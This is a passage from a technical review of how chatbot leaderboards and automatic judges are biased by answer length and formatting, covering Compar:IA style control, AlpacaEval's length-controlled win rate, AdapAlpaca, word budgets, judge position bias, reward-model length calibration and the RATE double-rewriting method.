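For two otherwise equal models, 27% higher odds would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, and 11% higher odds would raise it to about 53%. The last column covers only 127,092 votes because some answers were too short or otherwise unsuitable for the language measurements. On those votes, the estimate for bold is 20.4% with formatting features alone, so the fall to 11.0% comes from the added features, not the smaller sample.

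It's tempting to ask which of these figures is the real effect of bold type, but votes of this kind can't supply one. Suppose that the difference in bold between two answers always equalled the difference in lists. Calling that shared difference $z$, the regression would contain

$$\gamma_{\text{bold}}\,z + \gamma_{\text{lists}}\,z = (\gamma_{\text{bold}} + \gamma_{\text{lists}})\,z$$

The votes would then determine only the sum of the two coefficients. Giving all the credit to bold would fit the votes as well as giving it all to lists or splitting it equally. In real data, the two features sometimes vary separately, and the regression uses the votes where they do to divide the credit. The rarer those votes are, the less data the regression has for dividing it.

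A smaller experiment shows how unstable the division between style features can be. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained the same base model into a chatbot, and people voted between the results. The agents then trained their chatbots further, and people voted again. The researchers fitted LMSYS's four style features separately to each round. The coefficient for bold went from 0.22 to −0.01, headers from −0.01 to 0.12, lists from 0.29 to 0.22 and length from 0.17 to 0.39. Yet the four coefficients add up to 0.68 in the first round and 0.73 in the second. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features therefore had about the same advantage both times, although lists and bold had the largest coefficients in the first round and length had the largest in the second. The margins of error are wide, with only about 800 votes in the first round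 and 1,100 in the second, and some of the change may be real, since the chatbots had changed too.

The French study has far more votes, so chance matters much less. Its 95% interval for bold in the joint model runs from 8.8% to 13.6%. But the estimate still depends on which features the analyst includes. The 11% figure is for bold type among answers that match on the 12 other measurements, so it still includes the effect of anything unmeasured that tends to accompany bold. If writers of good answers use bold to pick out the points that matter, part of the 11% comes from their choice of points. Measuring that choice and adding it to the model would probably shrink the figure again.

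The 8.3% for length needs similar care because it captures only part of what a long answer gains in this regression. The joint model also contains the plain type-token ratio, which falls as answers get longer, and a ratio one standard deviation higher goes with 26.3% lower win odds. A long answer therefore also gains from its low ratio. Leaving out this gain makes the 8.3% look smaller beside the LMSYS result, in which length outweighed all the formatting features.

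The estimate for MATTR is more reliable because MATTR is almost unrelated to length in these data. The estimate was 16.0% among randomly paired models, 13.3% when the researchers left out capitalized words as a rough way of removing names, and 11.7% when they left out common function words such as articles. It is less clear what voters are responding to. They may dislike repetition, or they may prefer specific detail, which can require more different words. In the second case, vocabulary variety would partly measure substance, and Zilinskas and colleagues avoid calling it "richness" for a similar reason.

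A single coefficient can also hide differences between tasks. Code blocks seem to make no difference when all the votes are pooled and the regression includes only formatting. But when the researchers sorted prompts by task, code blocks went with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. Code blocks make code easier to copy but serve no purpose in a letter. The sorting was rough, since it relied on French keywords and left about a third of prompts unclassified. Still, the usual form of style control uses the same coefficients for every prompt, which will be wrong for some tasks if these differences are real.

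### How far the models move

Adjusting for formatting alone leaves the overall ranking mostly intact. The raw and adjusted ratings have a correlation of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But some models near the top fell far. Mistral Large 2512 dropped from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Small 2603 from 9th to 33rd. Both are from the French developer Mistral and format their answers heavily.

The full adjustment, which adds length and language, moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and the more concise Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 rose 34. GPT-5.3 rose 18 places after the formatting adjustment and 43 after the full one, so its rank depends heavily on which features an analyst controls for.

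These jumps change few predicted votes. The raw and formatting-adjusted ratings favour different models in 5.3% of the comparisons. Many of the models that changed places probably had close scores to begin with.

The arena's live leaderboard gave an even more striking example on 27 July 2026, when GPT-5.3 ranked 47th without style control and first with it. Mistral Medium 2508 fell from 2nd to 28th. (The live board's ranks don't match the study's because it uses different data and filters.) Anyone who already believed that GPT-5.3 was the better model will find the adjusted order more convincing, much as users in 2024 expected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to beat GPT-4o-mini. But the adjustment also lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th to 27th while the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed 4th, and an argument from plausible results has to count implausible ones like this too.

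### Comparing the rankings with capability benchmarks

If style control removes superficial influences on votes, we might expect the adjusted ranking to agree better with tests that don't use votes. Zilinskas and colleagues took scores from an archive kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Their main comparison was with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of capability. The other benchmarks test graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2), programming (SciCode and Aider Polyglot) and a mixture of skills (LiveBench).

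They matched a model only if the arena and the benchmark used the same version, and required at least ten matches. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair of rankings, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the matched models.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting control | Formatting control minus raw (95% interval) | Full adjustment |
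|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | −0.014 (−0.079 to +0.054) | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | −0.011 (−0.063 to +0.035) | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | −0.142 (−0.485 to +0.097) | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | −0.049 (−0.367 to +0.209) | 0.303 |
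| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | −0.014 (−0.149 to +0.073) | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | −0.036 (−0.314 to +0.199) | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with each of the seven benchmarks, but the interval for each change includes zero. The seven results aren't independent, because each compares the same two arena rankings, many of the same models appear in several rows, and a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. It is therefore less surprising that they all point in the same direction than it would be if they were independent.

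The Epoch Capabilities Index row is the most informative, with 38 models. The top of its interval is an improvement of 0.054, so formatting control is unlikely to increase agreement by much for those models. This is evidence against the adjusted ranking being a much better guide to capability. The smaller comparisons provide very little information. On LiveBench, the data are compatible with anything from a large loss of agreement to a moderate gain.

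The test also could have found only a small difference, because two nearly identical rankings have nearly the same correlation with any third ranking. The full adjustment changes the order more, and it lowered the correlation by 0.081 on the Epoch index and 0.088 on GPQA Diamond. It raised the correlation only on Aider Polyglot, by 0.158 with just ten models. All seven intervals for the full adjustment also include zero.

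The main comparison leaves out some of the models that moved most. The adjustment moved GPT-5.3 to first place and Mistral Medium 2508 to 28th, but neither has a matching entry in the Epoch index, so the index can't be used to check those moves. If GPT-5.3 is far more capable than Mistral Medium, including them would have improved the adjusted ranking's result.

Using benchmarks to judge the adjustment has a deeper problem. In the French data, models that format more tend to have higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60). Suppose the companies with the most capable models are also the best at training them to format attractively. Formatting would then be a clue to capability, and removing its influence could lower the correlation with benchmarks even if voters were choosing bold type for its own sake. A lower correlation therefore wouldn't prove that the raw ranking is fairer. Mathematics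 and coding tests also don't cover everything that counts as substance in an arena, where someone may want advice on a difficult conversation with a landlord.

By contrast, formatting control raised the correlation with Arena's rankings in all four comparisons: by 0.008 for the raw overall ranking, 0.017 for the raw French ranking, 0.040 for the style-controlled overall ranking, and 0.072 for the style-controlled French ranking. Again, every interval includes zero. The gains are larger for the style-controlled rankings, as one would expect if both arenas apply a similar correction. Making the same adjustment can bring two arenas into agreement even if the adjustment is wrong, so this is weak evidence that it is right.

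The experiment by Huang and colleagues provides a second comparison with benchmarks. In its first round, style control cut the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated of the ten chatbots from 365 points to 208, but the correlation between human ratings and progress on 12 capability benchmarks only fell from 0.73 to 0.72. Ten models are too few to detect a modest difference, but the result is consistent with the French one.

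Some researchers already treat the adjusted ranking as the better standard. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) assessed automatic tests by how well they reproduced Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models. They chose that ranking to reduce possible biases. The precaution is reasonable, but neither comparison with benchmarks gives it much support.

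### Single questions and longer conversations

Compar:IA records when in a conversation each vote took place, so Zilinskas and colleagues could compare votes cast after one question with votes cast after several. About 11% of votes came after several questions. With only formatting in the regression, a one standard deviation increase in bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning after one question and 7.4% higher odds after several. In the joint model, the increases were 15.8% and 3.1%. The increase associated with vocabulary variety fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

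One explanation is that bold type helps people find their way around an answer when they know little else about the two models, as research on visual cues in teaching materials might suggest. After several exchanges, they have seen how each model handles corrections and retains earlier instructions, so they may rely less on layout.

However, people chose for themselves how long to continue a conversation. Someone with a quick factual question may skim two answers, vote for the clearer one and leave. Someone debugging a program may go back and forth until one model's code runs, then vote for that model. Bold type would matter less in the second conversation even if neither person's attitude to formatting changed. People may also keep going because the first two answers were hard to choose between. Allowing the effect of formatting to vary by subject left the contrast almost unchanged, but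 these conversations differ in more than subject.

Part of the contrast may come from how the regression counts bold phrases. It totals them over everything the voter has seen, so the gap between two models' counts probably grows as a conversation goes on. If voters respond to the density of bold text, each additional phrase will appear to matter less in a long conversation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for list items fell only slightly, from 9.0% to 7.8%.

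### What the researchers recommend

Zilinskas and colleagues want arenas to publish the raw and adjusted rankings together, so that visitors can see how much a model's place depends on measured presentation. GPT-5.3, for example, was 1st in one ranking and 47th in the other, and a visitor who saw only one of them wouldn't have known about the difference.

They also ask arenas to state what an adjustment removes. Controlling for length may remove some credit for completeness, which can be defensible as long as nobody presents the result as the one correct ranking. They warn that developers who care about their ranking may respond to the link between formatting and votes by making their models' answers more conspicuous, though the study can't measure whether that has happened.

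Finally, they propose an experiment in which an arena would randomly vary the formatting of identical content to test whether the votes change. If bold type mainly guides readers who have little else to judge by, adding or removing it should affect votes more after one question than after several.

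## AlpacaEval and after: removing the effect of length

Chatbot Arena and Compar:IA apply their corrections to human votes. Several months before LMSYS introduced style control, researchers had applied the same kind of correction to a judge model's verdicts in AlpacaEval, a standard automatic benchmark for chatbots in 2024. A run cost less than ten dollars and took under three minutes, so developers could repeat it after every change to a model.

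AlpacaEval no longer covers the leading models. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* dates the last official leaderboard to 27 December 2024. Current models appear on live rankings based on users' votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists new models added in October 2026, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that adjusts votes for length, formatting and loading time. Researchers still report AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate when they compare training methods, and the debate over that number is the most detailed on how to remove the effect of length.

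### Why long answers won

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, drawn from five earlier test sets. The tested model and a fixed reference model both answer each instruction. A judge model receives the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The second version of the benchmark used GPT-4 Turbo as both the reference and the judge.

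The designers knew that evaluators favored longer answers. According to their documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* reproduces, when two answers differed by more than 30 characters, paid human raters chose the longer one 64% of the time and the original GPT-4 judge 68%. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of human raters on 62.2% of comparisons, nearly as often as a single rater did (65.7%). But the rule's ranking of nine models had a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking, compared with 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge's ranking.

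A modest preference for length can badly distort a public leaderboard, because developers can train models to exploit it. In March 2024, a model that the company Snorkel had built on an open Mistral model had a win rate of 34.9%, with answers averaging 2,616 characters. GPT-4's June 2023 version had a win rate of 15.8%, with answers averaging 1,140 characters. After Dubois and colleagues corrected for length, the win rates were nearly equal, at 30.0% and 30.2% respectively.

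### The regression, term by term

Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the reference answers. They predicted the judge's verdict on instruction $x$ from three terms:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the reference model (the "baseline"), and logistic is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns any number into a probability.

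The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in strength between the two models, as in an arena.

The second term covers length. It divides the difference in length between the two answers by $s$, the standard deviation of such differences, and applies the tanh function to the result. Tanh is nearly linear for small differences and levels off at 1 for large ones, so the first few hundred extra characters count for much more than the next few hundred. The coefficient $\phi_m$ describes how strongly the verdicts on this model are associated with length. AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, while style control uses the same one for all models.

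In the third term, $\gamma_x$ describes how hard instruction $x$ is for the reference model, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ describes how much that difficulty affects this comparison. For example, a reference model that is especially good at coding will win more often on coding requests, regardless of answer length. Including this term accounts for some of the variation in the verdicts and makes the other estimates more precise.

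Dubois and colleagues first estimated the difficulty of each instruction from the results of all the models on the leaderboard. They then fitted the remaining parameters for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, recalculated the win probability for every instruction, and took the average.

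Suppose a model has a strength difference of −0.5 and a length coefficient of 0.8, and that $s$ is 600 characters. On a coding request, its answer is 600 characters longer than the reference. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61. On a request for a letter, its answer is 1,200 characters longer, and the length term is 0.8 × tanh(2), or 0.77. With made-up values for the instruction term, the calculation looks like this:

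| Request | Model | Length | Instruction | Sum | Predicted win rate | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −0.50 | +0.61 | −0.30 | −0.19 | 45% | 31% |
| Letter | −0.50 | +0.77 | +0.30 | +0.57 | 64% | 45% |

If these were the only two instructions, the model's win rate would be 55% before the correction and 38% after it. A model that writes shorter answers than the reference has a negative length term, so removing that term raises its score. The reference answers, from GPT-4 Turbo, were long, averaging 2,049 characters, so many well-known models gained. Claude 3 Opus, for example, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

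### Testing the correction

If a correction for length works, telling a model to write more or less should not change its score much. To test this, Dubois and colleagues told several models to answer "with as much detail as possible", or to be as concise as they could without leaving out necessary information.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Brief | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
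| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers varied by 41 percentage points before the correction and by 10 after it. For Claude 2.1, the correction reduced the range only from 15 points to 12.

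It's hard to say how much of the remaining variation is error, because asking for more detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, and a model told to be brief may leave out something useful. GPT-4 Turbo's brief answers may deserve to lose slightly more than half the time.

The second test compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's. Length control raised the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The arena's ranking at the time was not adjusted for length, and its voters also tended to choose longer answers. One likely reason the correlation still rose is that some developers had tuned their models to the judge's preference for length, which gave them a bigger advantage on AlpacaEval than with human voters.

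The size of the gain depends on the arena ranking used. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, repeated the comparison with the larger August 2024 ranking. Length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation with the unadjusted version only from 0.944 to 0.953, but raised its correlation with the arena's own length-adjusted version from 0.917 to 0.969. The second increase is weaker evidence because both rankings had been adjusted for length.

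Ordering the best models is also harder than separating good models from bad ones. LMSYS (2024) found a correlation of 0.908 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and the arena for 20 top models. LMSYS's own automatic benchmark, Arena-Hard, had a correlation of 0.941 with the arena.

Correcting for length creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's answers down to a few characters and leave only the best ones at full length. The short answers would lose, the regression would attribute the losses to their length, and the model would get credit for how it might have done with longer answers. Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers and got a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled one of 25.9%. They then added a mild penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before length. This cut the controlled win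 rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and barely affected models whose answers had not been manipulated.

### Length or information

Dubois and colleagues treated the effect of length as something to remove. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judge models mostly reward the information in long answers. They split the quality of an answer, as a judge perceives it, into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and politeness, and by definition not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

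They measure information mass as conditional entropy, or how much an answer adds to what is already in the instruction:

$$H(Z \mid X) = H(X, Z) - H(X)$$

The calculation converts instructions $X$ and answers $Z$ into lists of numbers called embeddings, then measures how widely the embeddings spread out in different directions. Introducing a new subject increases the spread, but repeating a sentence does not.

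In one set of experiments, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers with various faults or strengths, keeping the information mass close to that of its ordinary answers. In another, they asked it for concise or detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo judged each set against ordinary answers.

| Type of answer | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 50.0% |
| Same text three times | 0.57 | 13.0% |
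| Padded with unrelated details | 0.58 | 9.3% |
| Illogical | 0.57 | 3.0% |
| Especially logical | 0.57 | 57.1% |
| Concise | 0.48 | 16.0% |
| Detailed | 0.61 | 66.3% |

Pasting the same text three times cut the win rate to 13%, so the judge doesn't simply reward length. But such repetition is obvious, so the result is little evidence of how the judge treats subtler padding, such as an introduction that restates the question.

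The concise and detailed answers also don't show whether the judge responded to length or to information, because the two changed together. The concise answers averaged 112 words and the detailed ones 488, compared with 373 for ordinary answers. Asking a model to change an answer's length can accidentally change other features too, which may explain part of the measured length effect.

Information mass is also a poor measure of useful information. The answers padded with unrelated details scored slightly higher on it than ordinary answers but lost more than 90% of their comparisons. A false statement can raise the measure as much as a true one. Hu and colleagues are probably right that much of the advantage of long answers comes from their content, but their experiments don't show how much.

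### Comparing answers with references of similar length

Hu and colleagues also proposed a different remedy, AdapAlpaca, which has five reference answers to each instruction, all by GPT-4. The first has up to 200 words, the second 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares each answer from the tested model with the reference in the same length range.

To test this, they recruited 25 professionals and researchers with expertise in language models to compare three sets of answers with both kinds of reference. The sets were GPT-4's concise answers, its detailed answers, and answers from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic.

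| Answers | Usual reference: people | Usual reference: judge | Length-controlled | Matched reference: people | Matched reference: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The judge's win rates were within about one percentage point of human win rates when the references were matched for length, compared with gaps of three to five points with the usual reference. Matching lengths therefore seems to remove some of the disagreement between this judge and people, at least for answers from one model.

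Hu and colleagues also conclude that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable, because it differs from the human win rate by up to 24 points. This comparison is unfair because the human raters saw answers of different lengths, while the regression estimates what would happen at equal lengths. The human results with references matched for length are a better yardstick, and they reduce the gaps to about 6, 2 and 10 points. The regression did worst on the third set of answers. It rated them no better than ordinary ones, although people preferred them even to references of similar length, so it seems to have removed credit for real quality.

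Even this comparison is inexact, because there is more than one way to make lengths equal. The regression estimates how a concise answer would fare if it were as long as GPT-4's usual one. AdapAlpaca instead compares the concise answer with a shorter reference.

AdapAlpaca also gives a rough idea of how much length contributes to the gains from preference training. Hu and colleagues tested the open Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO lengthened the 70-billion-parameter model's answers from an average of 184 words to 267. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, so 84% of the gain remained after matching for length. For the two smaller models, 68% and 79% remained.

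### Enforcing a word budget

Another way to match lengths is to give every model the same length limit. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four openly available models summarized 200 science articles from the Guardian, with a target length of 10% of the article, and four judge models compared the summaries in pairs.

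Asking models for a specific length did not reliably make their summaries equally long. The model best at meeting the target length came within 10% of it in 60% of its first drafts, and the worst did so in 7%. In the comparisons of these drafts that produced a winner, the longer summary won 74% of the time.

The researchers then enforced the limit with a loop of generating, counting and refining:

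1. The model writes a summary, and a simple program counts the words.
2. If the count is within 10% of the target, the summary is accepted. Otherwise, the model gets a message with its word count, the target and the difference, and writes a new version.
3. After five failed attempts, the model starts a fresh conversation with a lower stated limit, at first 80% of the target and then 60%. The program still checks each summary against the real target.
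4. After 100 attempts, the researchers keep the closest version.

Only four of the 800 summaries reached the cap of 100 attempts. The feedback doesn't specify which facts to add or drop, so the researchers don't steer the content.

After lengths were controlled, the longer summary's share of wins fell to about 57%. The average length difference between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one.

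Some of that fall probably reflects better summaries, not just the removal of a bias. GLM-4.5-Air, which took part in half of the comparisons, was furthest from the target length, with first drafts at a median of 23% of it. A summary that short will usually lack important facts, so a judge may be right to reject it. The loop gave the model room to include those facts.

The remaining 57% is also hard to interpret. Judges may be responding to a difference of a few words, or to an extra fact those words contain. Zarei and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the summaries, so nobody knows which set of verdicts was closer to human preference.

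### Answer order once lengths are equal

The judges often changed their verdicts on the length-controlled summaries when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries. When they had to choose a winner, the judges picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, on between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. At least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong.

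The favoured position depended on the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders for 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

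Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't find a difference in quality. That fits with all the summaries being close in meaning. But the pairs that flipped were hardly more similar than the others, with an average similarity of 0.876 compared with 0.868 on a scale where identical texts score 1. If difficulty caused the flips, these measures didn't detect it. The flip rates also come only from the length-controlled summaries, so they don't show whether order mattered less before length was controlled. All four judges date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

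Showing each pair in both orders prevents position from favouring one model, because if the verdict flips with the order, each model gets one win. But a split result doesn't show which answer is better. Zarei and colleagues tried to get steadier verdicts by having the judge write notes on each summary, then compare the two on four criteria with the option of a tie. This cut disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65%, compared with judging the same criteria without notes or ties. However, much of this consistency came from ties, which judges called in both orders in 51 to 67% of comparisons. They picked the same winner in both orders in only 9 to 29%.

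In ordinary comparisons of overall quality, offering a tie without the notes increased disagreement in six of the eight settings, partly because judges called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other.

### Correcting reward models for length

Reward models can also favour long answers, and chatbots trained on their scores may then write longer ones. Huang and colleagues, who had rerun the AlpacaEval correlations, developed a correction that needs no retraining. They assume that a score is the answer's quality plus a bonus that depends only on its length. They estimate the bonus by averaging the scores of answers of similar length, giving more weight to closer lengths, and then subtract it from the answer's score.

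Suppose a reward model gives an average of 2.0 to answers of about 500 characters and 3.0 to answers of about 1,500. A short answer scores 2.6 and a long one 3.2, so the long one wins. But the short answer is 0.6 above the average for its length and the long one is only 0.2 above, so the short one wins once the averages are subtracted.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better. The best version raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 percentage points across 33 reward models. The largest gains were about nine points, and the worst loss was about one. Because the answers are already labeled, this is more direct evidence than agreement with another ranking. Accuracy should have fallen if the subtraction had removed mostly real quality.

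The correction also helped in training. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with corrected scores from one reward model, its answers averaged 1,867 characters, compared with 2,404 with the original scores. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 51.4% with the corrected scores and 41.8% with the original ones. That measure favours methods that control length, but the average on eight other benchmarks was also higher, at 61.9 rather than 60.5. Both averages were slightly below 62.7, the model's average before this training.

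The method works only if good answers aren't longer on average than bad ones. If they are, long answers score higher partly because they are better, and the subtraction removes that part of their score too. Huang and colleagues provide a setting for such cases that removes only part of the estimated bonus, but the scores alone don't show how much to remove.

### Regression and matching compared

Suppose someone asks what to check before buying a used car. One model lists 12 checks in 350 words, and another lists five in 150 words. The longer answer is more useful because it mentions rust and outstanding loans.

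The regression has no variable for the extra checks, so setting the length term to zero can remove credit for them, as with style control. The method also assumes that the tanh curve describes the effect of length correctly. This assumption matters most for a model that almost always writes much more than the reference, because the estimate at equal length then relies on very few real cases.

AdapAlpaca doesn't need such a curve, and the judge compares actual texts. But it needs the reference answers to be equally strong for their length. The 350-word answer would be compared with a reference that may also list 12 checks, and the 150-word answer with one that may list five. Both models could score 50%, even though one helped the buyer more. A range of 200 words also leaves real differences in length, since a 20-word answer and a 190-word answer share a reference.

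Dubois and colleagues tried a simpler form of matching, which gives equal weight to the cases where the tested model's answer is longer and the cases where it is shorter. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena, barely above the raw figure. The method was also easy to game, because a few answers in one group could determine half the score. Cutting most of GPT-4's answers short raised its win rate by 41 points.

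A word budget changes the answers themselves. At 150 words each, the first model would have to choose its most important checks, which tests its judgment. But repeated rewriting can damage the content, and Zarei and colleagues checked only the length of the final summaries. They found that the number of rewrites was almost unrelated to the judges' verdicts, which is mildly reassuring.

Summaries of equal length can also differ in how much information they contain. Even with notes and ties allowed, the judges in that study contradicted themselves more often about which summary was more informative (a median of 43% of pairs) than about which was more fluent (4%). A length budget has no drawback when a summary has to fit a fixed space, because the limit is part of the task. But the car buyer set no limit, so deciding how much to write was part of answering well. All three methods leave that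 decision out of the score.

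## Double rewriting: changing one attribute of an answer

Regression and length matching both compare answers that differ in many ways besides length. Another approach is to have a language model change one attribute of a single answer and see how the score changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (*RATE*, 2024; published at ICML 2025) found that the language model usually changes other things too, and developed a correction that rewrites the answer twice. They designed the method for reward models, which usually score answers one at a time, but it also works for judge models that compare two.

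### Why comparing averages misleads

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a reward model favours long answers. The simplest test is to label each answer in a dataset as long or short and compare the average scores:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \text{average score of long answers} - \text{average score of short answers}$$

Reber and colleagues call this the naive estimate. If the people who wrote the long answers also knew more about the subject, a reward model that scores only correctness will still give long answers higher scores. Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't help, because length and correctness will be correlated in those too.

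The developer really wants to know how the score of the same answer would change if only its length changed. Write $X$ for the prompt, $R$ for the score, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ for the long and short versions of one answer. The average treatment effect is

$$\text{ATE} = E\left[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\right]$$

Normally an answer exists in only one version, long or short, so the other has to be estimated or written. The effect of length may also depend on how long the answer was originally, since expanding a two-line answer may raise its score more than trimming a full page lowers it. Statisticians therefore also report the effect separately for answers that were originally long and those that were originally short. Because being long is the "treatment" here, these are called the effect on the treated (ATT) and the effect on the untreated (ATU).

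It's less obvious what has to stay the same when length changes. *Text-Transport* (2023) distinguishes between natural and isolated effects, using the example of optimistic writing, which nearly always expresses positive emotion. The natural effect of optimism includes part of the effect of that emotion, and the isolated effect leaves it out. Similarly, the natural effect of length includes the effect of the extra information that long answers usually contain. The ATE above is an isolated effect, so it leaves this out.

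*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) requires that either value of an attribute be possible whatever the rest of the text contains. When this isn't true, the attribute's isolated effect can't be measured. For example, an answer that lists 12 things to check on a used car can't be cut to 20 words and keep the same content.

### What goes wrong with one rewrite

The obvious way to get the missing version is to ask a language model to write it. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else". If only the length changed, the difference in score between the original and the rewrite would be the effect of length.

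In practice, GPT-4o also corrects typos, removes stray HTML tags, tidies lists and makes the tone slightly more formal. One answer in the study begins "Pros for ssd's:" and runs its points together with hyphens. GPT-4o's longer version begins "Pros for SSDs:" and formats the points as a neat list. If the reward model scores the longer version higher, the reason could be the length or the tidying.

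### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite the rewrite. For length, the procedure works like this:

1. Label each original answer as long ($W = 1$) or short ($W = 0$), for instance by setting a threshold.
2. Ask the language model to make long answers shorter and short answers longer.
3. Ask it to reverse the change, starting from the text it has just written.
4. Score both rewrites and subtract the short one's score from the long one's. The original's score isn't used.
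5. Average these differences separately for the answers that began long and those that began short, then combine the two averages in proportion to the number of answers in each group.

Writing $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite of answer $y$ to the value $w$, and leaving out the prompt, the estimates are

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{long } y}\left[R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))\right]$$

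$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{ATU}} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{short } y}\left[R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))\right]$$

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{ATE}} = \frac{n_1\,\hat{\tau}_{\text{ATT}} + n_0\,\hat{\tau}_{\text{ATU}}}{n_1+n_0}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of long and short originals. With a judge model, the researcher shows it the two rewrites side by side instead of subtracting scores.

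An example from the paper shows why the second rewrite helps. The original text has the attribute under study and also contains typos.

| Version | Has the attribute | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so the attribute seems to lower the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. The two-point difference came from the typos, which the language model corrected in the first rewrite and didn't put back in the second.

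The extra rewriting is cheap. Two rounds for 25,000 film reviews cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, their estimates are correct on average and get closer to the true effect as the sample grows.

The first assumption is that rewriting errors don't depend on direction. The language model tends to produce certain grammar, wording and layout, and these tendencies must affect the text in the same way whether it is adding or removing the attribute. The second is that the errors simply add to the score, so that correcting a typo, for example, is worth the same in a long answer as in a short one.

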